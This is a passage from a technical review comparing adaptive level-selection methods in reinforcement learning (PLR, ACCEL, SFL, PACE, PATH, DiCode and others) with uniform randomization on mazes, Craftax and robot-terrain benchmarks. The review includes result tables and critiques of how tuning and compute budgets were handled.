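A likely cause is how JaxUED handles unfinished episodes. PLR runs the agent for a fixed number of steps on each level, here 256, and then moves to a new batch. If an episode takes 100 steps, the agent finishes two and abandons a third after 56 steps, before it can collect the reward. This is worthwhile for PLR because several attempts at a level let it score that level more accurately. Uniform randomization needs no scores, but earlier code ran it in the same way. In JaxUED, an unfinished episode carries on after the policy update, and the agent gets a new random level whenever an episode ends. Coward and colleagues did not run the old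 version for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from this change.

The standard budget was 245,760,000 environment steps per method, enough for 30,000 updates if every step is used for training. Robust PLR trained on about half its steps, yet scored only 3 points below uniform randomization. Two methods in the table got more steps, to match how the earlier libraries counted them. PAIRED got twice the budget because those libraries counted only the protagonist's steps. Steps on ACCEL's edited levels weren't counted either, so at its replay rate of 0.8, ACCEL took about 1.8 times as many steps as uniform randomization. It scored 3 points higher.

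Giving each method the same number of steps also favors uniform randomization. It ran for an hour and a half, while robust PLR and ACCEL ran for an hour because scoring a level requires no learning computations. With equal running time, robust PLR could have taken 50% more steps.

None of the differences between uniform randomization and the replay methods in JaxUED is statistically clear. PLR leads uniform randomization by 3 points, about one standard error. Coward and colleagues write that uniform randomization does significantly better than every other method with at most 25 walls, but its 7-point lead over PLR is only 1.4 standard errors. Only its lead over PAIRED is clear. Ten runs are also too few to reliably detect a true difference of 5 points in either direction.

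*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) explains that the 25-wall setting was meant to be hard because the agent trains on sparse grids and then takes the same tests as agents trained on denser ones. In this comparison, adaptive selection did not help most in the 25-wall setting, although it might be expected to do so by finding the few sparse levels that resemble real mazes.

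### Scores that follow success instead of learnability

To find the reason, Rutherford and colleagues examined which levels the methods select. In their navigation task, a wheeled robot steers continuously around obstacles using laser distance readings. They took the best PLR-trained agent and collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly by the agent's success rate p, from never solved to always solved. For each level, they compared the regret estimates with learnability, p(1 − p).

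MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered often scored as high as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value function is the cause, since an agent that sees only part of its surroundings can't predict its reward well.

The levels that each method stored had the following averages over training. The highest possible learnability is 0.25.

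| Levels | Average learnability | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels, before selection | 0.01 | 69% |
| Stored by PLR with PVL | 0.01 | 85% |
| Stored by PLR with MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
| Stored by ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
| Selected by learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

The levels PLR chose were hardly more learnable than random ones. PLR had mostly replaced levels the agent could not solve with levels the agent had already mastered, and the agent learns little from either kind. This would explain why PLR and uniform randomization perform so similarly.

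The average learnability of 0.01 in the first row also shows that there was a lot of room for improvement. An agent would get this average if it solved about 4% of levels half the time and always or never solved the rest. With so few informative levels, good selection should save most of the rollouts, according to the screening arithmetic in the mathematics section.

### Sampling For Learnability

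Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), is the screening procedure from the mathematics section. It measures the success rate on each random level directly instead of using the value function. Before each round of training, it stores between 100 and about 8,000 of the most learnable levels, depending on the task.

The main test used the CVaR measure described earlier, with ten episodes on each of 10,000 solvable levels. It evaluated each agent on its own worst levels rather than on a shared list.

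In single-robot navigation, all methods had similar mean success over the full 10,000 levels, so the mean alone gives little reason to prefer any of them. But SFL did better on the worst few per cent of levels.

With four robots sharing a map, PLR and ACCEL did not beat uniform randomization, while SFL beat all three, both on hand-designed maps and on 100 random ones. In the standard mazes, most methods scored about the same on the hand-designed tests, and SFL was again ahead on the worst random levels. SFL's advantage disappeared when the mazes had at most 30 walls instead of 60. In robot navigation, its advantage remained even with half the usual obstacles, probably because steering a robot past a few obstacles is still difficult.

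Other experiments also suggest that the score was the problem. One used an oracle that scored each level by the agent's failure rate, 1 − p, and drew only from solvable levels. On those levels the failure rate is close to true regret, and the oracle matched SFL. Without the solvability filter, the same score did poorly because it favoured impossible levels. PLR and ACCEL also improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC.

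The exact learnability formula mattered less. A version that favored all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 equally did worse than SFL, but it still beat PLR and ACCEL in navigation and beat PLR on the XLand-Minigrid grid-world tasks. Much of the benefit therefore came from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves.

SFL's screening takes even more steps in the maze task than in robot navigation. Before every 100 updates, SFL ran 25,000 levels for 2,000 steps each. This added 50 million screening steps to 6.6 million training steps, so SFL took more than eight times as many steps as uniform randomization. On parallel hardware, the screening added only 21 seconds to a 28-minute run, but the study doesn't compare the two methods at an equal number of steps.

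The four-robot comparison gave every method the same number of updates. An SFL run took about 25 hours on one machine and an ACCEL run took 18, so part of SFL's lead there may come from extra computing time. In single-robot navigation, SFL ran 6% fewer updates to offset its slower speed and still did better on the worst levels.

The method is also limited to deterministic tasks that end in either success or failure. If chance decides the outcome, as with the earlier server that ignores half of all requests, a level can have maximum learnability even though an agent can learn nothing from it.

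### Scoring levels by how much the agent changes

*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) scores a level by how far a training update on it moves the agent's parameters, the numbers that define its policy. It runs the agent on a new level, makes a trial update, measures the change in the parameters and then reverses the update. The score is the squared length of the change divided by the learning rate α.

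For a small update, the improvement on a level is roughly the gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) multiplied by the change in parameters. The simplest learning algorithm changes the parameters by α times the gradient, so the gradient equals the change divided by α, and the improvement is roughly the squared change divided by α. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real training algorithms don't follow this rule exactly, and they offer the argument only as motivation.

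The score overrates levels whose outcome is decided by chance, which matters outside mazes. Each rollout on such a level still changes the parameters in one direction or another. These changes cancel out over time, but the score measures only their size, so it stays high.

On 12 hand-designed mazes, with ten runs per method, PACE solved 83% on average. PLR solved 70%, robust PLR and ACCEL 65% each, and uniform randomization 60%. The second task was Craftax, a survival game with several floors, enemies and long-term goals. Uniform randomization earned an average reward of 27.7 in Craftax, beating the three older methods, PLR (25.4), robust PLR (23.8) and ACCEL (22.7). PACE reached 31.2 and beat uniform randomization on 18 of the 20 test levels. All methods trained for about a billion steps.

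The size of PACE's lead is uncertain because Yuan and colleagues chose their settings on the test levels. They searched 210 combinations of store size, replay rate and temperature (β). Uniform randomization has none of these settings, so only the adaptive methods could benefit from the search. A maze of 51 by 51 squares that was not used for tuning is a cleaner test. PACE solved it in 72% of trials, well ahead of every baseline.

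Two other problems make the results harder to judge. The main text and the appendix give different summary scores for Craftax, and the strongest baseline is robust PLR in the main text but uniform randomization in the appendix. The paper also does not compare PACE with SFL, the method most likely to rival it.

### Mazes where the agent needs a key

Random placement very rarely produces some important levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) added a key and a locked door to the mazes. In most random levels the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key, but it can solve the test mazes only by fetching the key first.

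Their new score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), gives high values to episodes in which the agent came close to success and then failed. Suppose the agent predicts a return of 0.3 at the start, sees the goal and predicts 0.8, then takes a wrong turn and gets nothing. The peak of 0.8 suggests what a better policy could have earned, so the estimated regret is about 0.8. PVL would give this episode a low score because the agent did worse than expected. The full formula averages this comparison over stretches of different lengths. Levels the agent has never solved score zero, which keeps out impossible ones.

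Mead and colleagues also built DEGen, which returns to a trained level builder. The builder fills in each square only when the agent first sees it, so it never has to place walls that the agent doesn't see. It also gets a reward soon after each choice, which avoids PAIRED's problem of a single reward at the end.

They tested three tasks, with eight runs per method. The third is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares.

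| Method and score | Plain mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| PLR with PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| DEGen with MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

The column for mazes with a key is the best evidence that the choice of score can matter more than the choice between adaptive and random selection. With the older scores, PLR did much worse than uniform randomization. With MNA, the same procedure drawing from the same random levels did much better, by 32 points, or about six standard errors. PLR runs took just under 7 hours, compared with 12 for uniform randomization. DEGen had a small lead over ACCEL with MNA, but it took almost 26 hours.

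No score was best everywhere. In Sokoban, MaxMC did as well as MNA in PLR and much better in ACCEL. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, since a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and agents trained with uniform randomization learned nothing useful. SFL did almost as badly, although it had beaten uniform randomization on both kinds of maze. Someone facing a new task would not know which score to use, and trying several takes computing time that these comparisons don't count.

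PAIRED did about as well as uniform randomization on plain mazes and very poorly on mazes with a key. Its antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist, so if neither has learned to use a key, both fail and the estimated regret is zero. The adversary then gets no reward for building mazes that require a key.

### How well researchers tuned the random baseline

Uniform randomization performs much better than it did in 2020. It never solved the Labyrinth maze in the experiments of Dennis and colleagues, but it solved 68% of trials for Yuan and colleagues and 51% for Mead and colleagues, who both built on JaxUED. Dennis and colleagues had a weak baseline even though they searched the shared settings equally for all methods.

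Rutherford and colleagues tuned uniform randomization most carefully, searching extensively for settings that suit it in single-robot navigation. They reused those settings for four robots and for mazes, and took the published defaults for XLand-Minigrid. Their baseline is therefore strongest in single-robot navigation, where average success was similar for all methods but SFL still did better on the worst levels. Mead and colleagues used one set of learning settings for all methods and describe no separate tuning for uniform randomization. They also left uniform randomization out when they enlarged the training mazes. Better learning settings probably wouldn't erase a 32-point lead on mazes with a key, but they might erase the 7-point lead of PLR with MaxMC on plain mazes.

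None of these studies tuned the range of levels that uniform randomization draws from. The two JaxUED settings suggest that this range matters. Raising the limit from 25 walls to 60 lifted uniform randomization from 0.54 to 0.69, a larger gain than any adaptive method's lead over uniform randomization in that library. Yuan and colleagues placed about 74 walls in every random maze, so their random baseline included few easy levels. A mix of sparse and dense mazes might have worked better, as a mix of terrain difficulties did for the Go1 robot.

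A tuned baseline would be easy to build for mazes with a key. A designer could generate random levels, run a standard path search on each, and keep a larger share of those where every route to the goal passes through the door. The search takes almost no time on a grid this small and uses no feedback from the agent. If training on these levels matched PLR with MNA, the advantage of adaptive selection would be that the designer didn't need to know beforehand that keys were the difficulty.

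## Experiments that change one condition at a time

The maze studies used different code, agents and test levels, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. A few experiments vary one condition and keep nearly everything else fixed. The clearest one varies the solvable share, which is the fraction of randomly drawn tasks that are possible at all. Uniform randomization failed almost completely when that share was tiny, but adaptive selection had no advantage when it was large.

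### When most random tasks are impossible

In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) trained agents on random pairs of a level and a task. Each level has up to six rooms containing balls, squares and keys in six colours, with doors between the rooms. Each task is a sequence of one to five steps, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. The agent gets a reward only if it completes the last step.

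They drew the pairs in two ways:

- The independent sampler draws the level and the task separately. Each step can be any of 889 conditions, so a task may require a purple square in a level that has none. Only 2.7% of the pairs are solvable.
- The level-conditioned sampler draws the level first and then builds the task from the objects in it. Some pairs are still impossible, for example because a key lies behind the locked door it opens, but 83.4% are solvable.

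With the independent sampler, uniform randomization scored zero on nearly all of the 150 hand-designed test problems. Its few successes were on very simple tasks, such as finding a yellow key in a single room (60%). Robust PLR and ACCEL, the two replay methods from the maze benchmarks, did well with that sampler too. With the level-conditioned sampler, all three methods scored about 91.6% on the test problems. The replay methods gained only about 1 to 3% from the change, so they must have been close to 90% already.

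This is the cleanest test of the condition because it changed only the sampler and kept the agent, learning algorithm, selection methods and test problems the same. With that change, a very large gap between the selection methods became a tie.

The screening arithmetic predicts a large gap when only 2.7% of pairs are solvable, because an agent can't learn from unsolvable ones. Uniform randomization had about 4.2 billion environment steps, of which at most about 113 million went to solvable pairs. An agent trained with the level-conditioned sampler would get that much useful practice in the first 3% of a run. Uniform randomization may therefore have failed because the run was too short, and one thirty times as long might have succeeded.

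The replay methods avoided this problem by storing pairs on which the agent had succeeded at least once. They scored pairs with MaxMC, which had predicted learnability poorly in robot navigation. MaxMC worked well here, probably because the scores mainly had to separate solvable pairs from impossible ones, on which the best past return is zero. By the end of training, nearly all the stored pairs were solvable. The other common estimate, PVL, did significantly worse with both samplers.

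The experiment does not isolate the effect of the solvable share, because changing the sampler also changed the difficulty of the solvable tasks. Long tasks are much more likely to mention a missing object, so the independent sampler produces very few long tasks that are solvable. About four-fifths of its solvable pairs have a single step, calculated from the solvability rates that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues give for each task length. The level-conditioned sampler spreads its solvable pairs fairly evenly over one to five steps. Mixing impossible pairs into the level-conditioned ones until only 2.7% were solvable would separate the two effects.

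However, the replay methods had the same shortage of long solvable tasks and overcame it. One version of ACCEL drew only the simplest problems, with one room, one object and one step, and made them harder through small random edits. It performed about as well as the other replay methods.

The level-conditioned sampler is a form of tuned randomization. It uses no feedback from the agent, only the rule that a task should refer to things that exist. Adding that rule raised uniform randomization from almost nothing to 91.6%. A designer who knows the difficulty beforehand can correct the random baseline, as with the mazes that need a key, unless checking whether a task is possible is as hard as solving it.

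Furelos-Blanco and colleagues repeated the comparison with tasks that can branch, so there may be two ways to finish. With the independent sampler (3.9% of problems solvable), robust PLR again did far better than uniform randomization. With the level-conditioned sampler (84.8% solvable), it did slightly worse than uniform randomization on the hand-designed problems and on the hardest of 10,000 random ones. They report tuning robust PLR and ACCEL but not uniform randomization, which makes the earlier tie and this small loss more striking. However, each result comes from five runs per method, so the small loss may be noise.

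### Early and late in training

The share of useful tasks also changes as the agent learns. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) provides some evidence on how this affects selection. Its method, PATH, requires a designer to specify which changes make an environment harder. In mazes, a path starts from an empty room and adds one to five blocks at a time. In BipedalWalker, where a simulated two-legged robot crosses rough ground, each move along a path makes the ground harder to cross, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps.

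PATH keeps a store of environments, each at some point along a path, and trains in two phases:

1. In the random phase, it picks stored environments with equal probability. Once the agent's average reward on an environment passes a threshold, PATH replaces it with a randomly chosen harder neighbour. If the agent has not passed after 20 to 25 attempts at training on it, PATH abandons the path and starts a new one from an easy environment.
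2. In the active phase, it picks stored environments in proportion to PVL. When the agent passes one, PATH adds several harder neighbours to the store and discards the environments with the lowest scores.

On BipedalWalker, PATH switched phases after 8,000 of 20,000 policy updates. Liu and Chen also ran each phase alone for all 20,000. On terrain with wide gaps, the random phase led early but then stalled. The active phase started slowly but kept improving and overtook it, though using one phase after the other worked best.

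We would expect this if the share of informative paths falls during training. At first the agent has mastered very little, so almost any path with a suitable start is useful, and concentrating on a few only narrows its experience. Later, random paths mostly cross terrain the agent already handles, so it becomes worthwhile to look for the exceptions.

The comparison is by number of updates rather than running time. Liu and Chen write that an update takes nearly twice as long in the active phase, but the difference appears larger on BipedalWalker, where a full run took about 60 hours with the random phase alone and 160 with the active phase alone. In 160 hours, the random phase could have made over 50,000 updates. Since it had stalled, the extra updates might not have helped much, but the experiment doesn't test this.

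It would also be wrong to read the result as a win for uniform randomization early in training. The random phase moves to harder environments only after the agent succeeds, so it already uses feedback, much like the terrain curriculum on the Go1 robot. The experiment compares two adaptive methods. True uniform randomization, which drew mazes and terrains from the full range, was a separate baseline and did worse on every test:

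| Test after 20,000 updates | Uniform randomization | PLR | ACCEL | PATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random mazes | 95.0% | 97.7% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| Ten hand-designed mazes | 66% | 79% | 84% | 98% |
| 1,000 random terrains | 1% | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| 1,000 random terrains, narrower range | 4.3% | 9.6% | 27.7% | 54.5% |

On mazes, PATH never left its random phase in 20,000 updates, so regret scores did not contribute to its 99.4% result. Liu and Chen also did a shorter run of 10,000 updates, in which they forced the switch to the active phase halfway. The random phase alone solved 70% of the hand-designed mazes, the active phase alone 59%, and the two in sequence 76%. The active phase alone did worse than the random phase alone, though it may have needed more time.

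The gap also depends on when training stops. On the same ten mazes, uniform randomization solved 18% after 10,000 updates and 66% after 20,000, while ACCEL went from 56% to 84%. ACCEL's lead shrank from 38 points to 18, so part of its advantage was that it learned faster. In JaxUED, with about 50% more environment steps, ACCEL led by only 3 points, although the newer code and different test mazes may explain some of that drop.

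### How much came from starting easy

The two methods with the largest gains on BipedalWalker, ACCEL and PATH, start from nearly flat ground and make the terrain harder step by step. PLR also uses feedback, but it draws new terrains from the same full range as uniform randomization, and it solved only 2% of the random terrains.

The full range is poor for training because it includes many terrains that no walker can cross. Liu and Chen narrowed the range for one of their tests but did not train uniform randomization on the narrower range. On Go1, random training on easy terrain matched an adaptive curriculum, so a similar baseline could have closed much of the gap here. Without that baseline, the increase from 1% to 11% shows that PATH beats an untuned baseline but provides little evidence about the effect of feedback.

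In the first of two further experiments, PATH moved on after exactly 20 attempts, whether or not it had reached the success threshold. It solved 7% of the random terrains, down from 11% but still more than ACCEL's 4%. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the easy-to-hard order. But the average reward over all 1,000 terrains fell from 43 to −6, below uniform randomization's 10, so the variant presumably did very badly on terrains it could not finish. The variant also still used regret scores in its second phase, so it was not a fixed curriculum.

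In the second experiment, PATH sometimes jumped to a random environment instead of a harder neighbour. When it jumped half the time, its success on the hand-designed mazes after 10,000 updates fell from 76% to 43%, below ACCEL's 56%. On BipedalWalker, its average reward fell from 198 to 139, about the same as ACCEL's 142. PATH's lead over ACCEL therefore depends on the designer getting the order mostly right. PATH still did much better than uniform randomization, which reached 18% on the mazes and a reward of 52 on BipedalWalker.

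### Small sets and large spaces

When there are few levels, uniform sampling soon covers them all. Liu and Chen tested this case with Leaper, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They trained each method on the same 300 levels and tested it on 100 others. Uniform randomization solved 57% of the test levels, ACCEL solved 51% and PLR solved 45%. PATH, which sorted the levels by the number of lanes and the speed of the cars and logs, solved 66%.

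Each run took about 8.2 million steps, so uniform randomization trained the agent for about 27,000 steps on each level. Liu and Chen suggest that this coverage explains why the random baseline did so well. But the standard errors are large, at 13 points for uniform randomization and 16 for ACCEL, and no method is clearly better or worse than uniform randomization. The Leaper results are better evidence that PLR and ACCEL can fail to help on a small set of levels than that they do harm.

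A robot's terrain can vary continuously, so there are unlimited possible levels. In *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) studied selection in such a space with an earlier version of BipedalWalker, in which two numbers set the height and spacing of stumps along a track. Their method, ALP-GMM, selects tracks by *learning progress*, which is how much the agent's reward on similar tracks has changed.

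After each attempt, ALP-GMM finds the most similar track the walker has tried before and computes learning progress as the absolute difference between the two rewards. Suppose the walker once earned 40 on a track with low stumps and now earns 180 on a similar one. Learning progress is 140, so the method will tend to choose more tracks like these. If the walker later forgets how to cross them and earns 60, learning progress is 120 and the method returns to those tracks. On stumps too high to climb, the walker falls every time and earns about the same reward, so learning progress stays near zero.

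To choose tracks, the method fits a few overlapping clusters to the last 250 tracks and their learning progress. It then draws a new track from one of the clusters, favouring clusters with high progress. It draws one track in five uniformly at random, so it can find progress elsewhere.

Portelas and colleagues halved the length of the walker's legs, which made most tracks in the space impossible. After 20 million steps, ALP-GMM's walkers had mastered 14.9% of the test tracks, and two other methods based on learning progress reached 10.6% and 8.6%. All three did significantly better than uniform randomization (p < 0.001). They also did better when the walker had legs of normal length, so their advantage in this space did not depend on having so many impossible tracks.

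With short legs, the walker did better still on a hand-designed curriculum, mastering more than 20%. The curriculum started with the easiest tracks and moved to harder ones whenever the walker's average reward was high enough. With normal legs, it led for the first 10 million steps but then fell back to the level of the two weaker learning-progress methods. Knowing which tracks were easy therefore helped most with short legs, when few of them were.

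In principle, learning progress avoids learnability's weakness on levels decided by chance. But ALP-GMM compares single attempts, so random differences can still be counted as progress. With the earlier server that ignores half of all requests, two successive results will differ half the time, and the measured progress will average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Avoiding this requires averaging many attempts before comparing, which takes more rollouts.

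*TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) tests these conditions separately, comparing seven adaptive methods with uniform randomization. In one test, most tracks are impossible for the walker. In another, most are trivial, as they would be for an agent that has already learned a lot. Uniform randomization wastes most of its rollouts in both cases. Other tests cover walkers that forget old skills and spaces where tracks with similar settings can differ greatly in difficulty.

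The benchmark also lists what each method needs to know in advance. One method requires an easy enough starting task and a reward level that counts as mastery. Another requires a description of the starting and final tasks. Uniform randomization is not given this information. A fair baseline for such methods would sample at random from a range chosen with the same knowledge, just as a fair comparison would count tuning runs in the budget.

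Romac and colleagues found that some methods without such knowledge were competitive with those that had it. None of the methods came close to solving Parkour, the hardest environment. In Parkour, six numbers control the terrain, the water level and the objects to climb, and the agent's body varies from one run to the next.

### Rewards at the end of a long sequence

In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Farhi and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in Minecraft, where it must obtain other items before it can attempt most items. They told the agent which item to obtain and chose the next items by learning progress, defined as the change in the agent's probability of success.

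The agent learned much more efficiently and performed far better than uniform baselines, but the full gain can't be credited to the choice of tasks. The agent also earned a bonus within each episode for obtaining new items, limited to those it could not yet obtain reliably, and this bonus improved performance by itself.

Yuan and colleagues tested PACE in Craftax, a survival game with a similar structure. An agent needs tools to mine iron, iron to make armour, and armour to survive on the lower floors. In those tests, uniform randomization beat every adaptive method except PACE.

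Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, found something similar with a stronger agent. They trained every method for two billion steps, with eight runs each. The best baseline, with an average reward of 41.59, was ordinary training on a new random world every episode, which is uniform randomization in the usual sense. PLR and Rutherford and colleagues' SFL did not beat it, and neither did a variant that the study labels domain randomization, which reuses a batch of random worlds for a while before replacing it.

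The likely reason is that the random worlds differ too little in what an agent can learn from them. A random seed determines where the water, stone and ore are, but not which tools the agent needs or how strong the monsters are. If an agent can't get past the first floor in one world, it probably can't in another. Similarly, choosing among tool errors would help little if they all occurred at step 100 and the agent rarely reached step 40. SFL also made fewer policy updates, because its screening steps counted toward the budget.

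### Creating levels that random draws never produce

Mitsides and colleagues then changed the set of levels itself. Their method, DiCode, has a language model write the code for new versions of the game. A version can place the agent next to a workbench, give it better equipment, weaken the monsters or set a particular goal. The method proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a level that the agent completes at least half the time, but whose existing variations the agent fails more than three-quarters of the time.
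2. It gives the language model a description of this level and the agent's success rates, both on the level and on the achievements in the full game.
3. The model describes a new level and writes the code for it, and the method discards code that doesn't run.
4. The agent trains on a mixture of new levels, stored levels and the full game, which always takes up 20% of the steps.

In one case the agent had learned to craft iron armour with a workbench and plenty of materials nearby. The model then wrote a version with no workbench and fewer materials. Later levels added more monsters, and eventually some required the agent to descend to the second floor.

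Agents trained with DiCode earned an average reward of 48.55 on 1,024 new worlds of the full game, 17% more than with ordinary training. The differences were larger for late-game achievements. DiCode agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best baseline, and reached the second dungeon floor in 32%, compared with 9%. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, while the baselines almost never did.

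Several variants, with five runs each, show what mattered:

| Version | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
| Random choice of the level to build on | 46.44 |
| New goals only, with the game otherwise unchanged | 42.82 |
| No information about the agent or earlier levels | 41.12 |
| Ordinary training on random worlds | 41.59 |

The fourth version is the most relevant to the value of feedback. The same language model wrote new levels with the same freedom to change the game, but without seeing the agent's success rates, and the gain disappeared. The model also had no description of an earlier level to build on, so the missing success rates may not explain the whole loss. This is still a better comparison than most because both versions used the same generator.

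The third version shows that, even with feedback, choosing suitable goals helped little unless the model could also change the equipment, the surroundings or the rules. For example, an agent that begins with a sword and armour can practise fighting gnomes, which it would otherwise almost never reach. This resembles starting a test from a state saved just before a late fault.

Choosing the earlier level at random reduced the average reward by only about 2 points, but it cut success against gnome warriors from 14.7% to 0.6%. Average reward alone would not have shown most of the benefit of careful selection, because the average depends mainly on common early achievements, which the agent learns either way.

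The budget of two billion steps includes the generated levels but not the language model's computation. Replacing that model, Qwen3-235B, with versions of 80 and 30 billion parameters lowered the average reward to 45.88 and 44.38. A comparison at equal total computation would give ordinary training more steps. It's unclear how much that would close the gap, particularly for achievements where the baselines had almost no successes to learn from.

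### The results by condition

The table gives success rates unless otherwise noted. The random baselines differ in quality. In particular, the BipedalWalker baseline drew from a range that included many impossible terrains.

| Condition | Study | Uniform randomization | Adaptive selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% of pairs solvable | Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | Almost nothing | Close to 90% |
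| 83.4% of pairs solvable | Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | About 91.6% | About 91.6% |
| Branching tasks, 84.8% solvable | Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | Slightly better | Slightly worse (robust PLR) |
| Hand-designed mazes, short training | Liu and Chen | 18% | ACCEL 56%, PATH 76% |
| Hand-designed mazes, twice the training | Liu and Chen | 66% | ACCEL 84%, PATH 98% |
| Terrains from a mostly impossible range | Liu and Chen | 1% | PLR 2%, ACCEL 4%, PATH 11% |
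| Only 300 training levels | Liu and Chen | 57% | PLR 45%, ACCEL 51%, PATH 66% |
| Short-legged walker, most tracks impossible | Portelas and colleagues | Significantly worse | 8.6% to 14.9% |
| Minecraft items with prerequisites | Kanitscheider and colleagues | Far worse | Far better, with an exploration bonus |
| Craftax, choosing among random worlds | Mitsides and colleagues | Reward of 41.59 | No better (PLR and SFL) |
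| Craftax, creating new levels | Mitsides and colleagues | Reward of 41.59 | Reward of 48.55 |

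## Terrain curricula for simulated four-legged robots

In Liu and Chen's BipedalWalker experiments, uniform randomization drew from a range full of impossible terrain, and they did not also test training on an easier range. Gilewicz and colleagues included that baseline in their benchmark of fourteen treatments on five simulated robots, with five seeds each (350 runs). On random terrain, training Go1 on easier levels without feedback nearly matched the adaptive curriculum. On unfamiliar kinds of terrain, feedback helped further, though not on every robot.

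### Promotion and demotion

The standard adaptive curriculum for walking robots grew out of work by Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*. Their method kept a changing collection of terrain settings and favoured those of medium difficulty for the current policy. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a simpler rule inspired by video games. Thousands of simulated robots share one policy, and each starts in the middle of a square of terrain:

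- A robot that walks off the edge of its square moves up to a harder one.
- A robot that covers less than half the distance its commanded speed requires moves down.
- A robot that completes the hardest level goes to a random level, so the policy keeps practising on all of them.

*LoComposition* (2026) describes using the version of this rule included in the simulator Isaac Lab. Rudin and colleagues call it essential to begin on easier terrain, but starting with random draws from easy terrain might meet that requirement just as well.

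### Eight terrain settings and two controls

The benchmark's robots are Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and Wrocław University of Science and Technology's W01-TEK. Each has to follow a commanded speed and direction without seeing the ground. A robot succeeds if it never falls and ends far enough from its starting point. The required distance depends on the robot's size.

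Eight numbers define a level. Five set the size of the obstacles in the table below, for a robot of reference size. The other three set the stair width, bump spacing and block width.

| Obstacle | Full difficulty | A quarter of full difficulty | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 20° down to 18° up | 5° down to 4.5° up | 2° down to 1.8° up |
| Stair height | 8 cm down to 5 cm up | 2 cm down to 1.25 cm up | 0.8 cm down to 0.5 cm up |
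| Smooth bumps | Up to 10 cm | Up to 2.5 cm | Up to 1 cm |
| Trench width | Up to 6 cm | Up to 1.5 cm | Up to 0.6 cm |
| Block height | Up to 6 cm | Up to 1.5 cm | Up to 0.6 cm |

To make a level θ easier, Gilewicz and colleagues shrink all eight numbers towards their values on flat ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d(θ − θ_flat).

The difficulty d runs from 0 to 1. A level with a 12° slope and 4 cm steps at d = 1 has a 3° slope and 1 cm steps at d = 0.25.

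In each round, every treatment trains on 256 levels, with 32 copies of the robot on each. Four treatments matter most here:

- Uniform randomization (DR) draws new levels at full difficulty.
- DR-easy draws levels in the same way but shrinks them all to d = 0.1.
- DR-mixed gives each level its own random difficulty between 0 and 1.
- The terrain curriculum keeps the same 256 random terrains for the whole run and changes only their difficulty, in steps of 0.1. A terrain starts somewhere between 0 and 0.5. It gets harder when at least half of its 32 robots succeed, and easier when they travel less than half the commanded distance on average.

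DR-easy and DR-mixed are the controls. They use no feedback, so they show the effect of easier levels alone. The other ten treatments are versions of robust PLR, SFL, ACCEL and PAIRED, the level-selection methods from the maze benchmarks.

After training, each policy attempted thousands of random levels at three difficulties. It also attempted seven kinds of structured terrain, such as staircases, waves and trenches, that none of the treatments used in training.

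### The gains on Go1

| Training on Go1 | Random levels, d = 0.25 | Random levels, d = 0.5 | Random levels, d = 1 | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization (DR) | 34.9% | 18.8% | 3.9% | 30.2% |
| DR-easy | 61.6% | 46.8% | 13.2% | 38.6% |
| DR-mixed | 61.2% | 48.1% | 15.8% | 42.5% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 50.6% | 19.1% | 45.8% |

The first column shows the earlier results, in which both controls nearly tied with the terrain curriculum, though neither used feedback. On held-out terrain, the curriculum beat uniform randomization by 15.6 points and DR-mixed beat it by 12.3, or 79% of the curriculum's gain. The 3.3-point gap between them is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be noise.

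The near-tie at d = 0.25 may partly reflect a ceiling. Some commands make the robot turn too much to reach the required distance, so even a perfect walker would succeed only about 70% of the time. Three treatments scored above 61%, which left little room for them to differ. On full-difficulty levels, where there was plenty of room, DR-mixed achieved 78% of the curriculum's gain, about the same as on held-out terrain.

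Uniform randomization trained on the same distribution as the full-difficulty test, yet it had the lowest average on that test of all fourteen treatments. DR-easy's average was more than three times as high, although it never trained above a tenth of full difficulty. Its policies trained on upward steps of at most 0.5 cm but could climb 3.5 cm stairs half the time. Uniform randomization trained on steps of up to 5 cm, and its policies could climb only 3.0 cm stairs at the same success rate.

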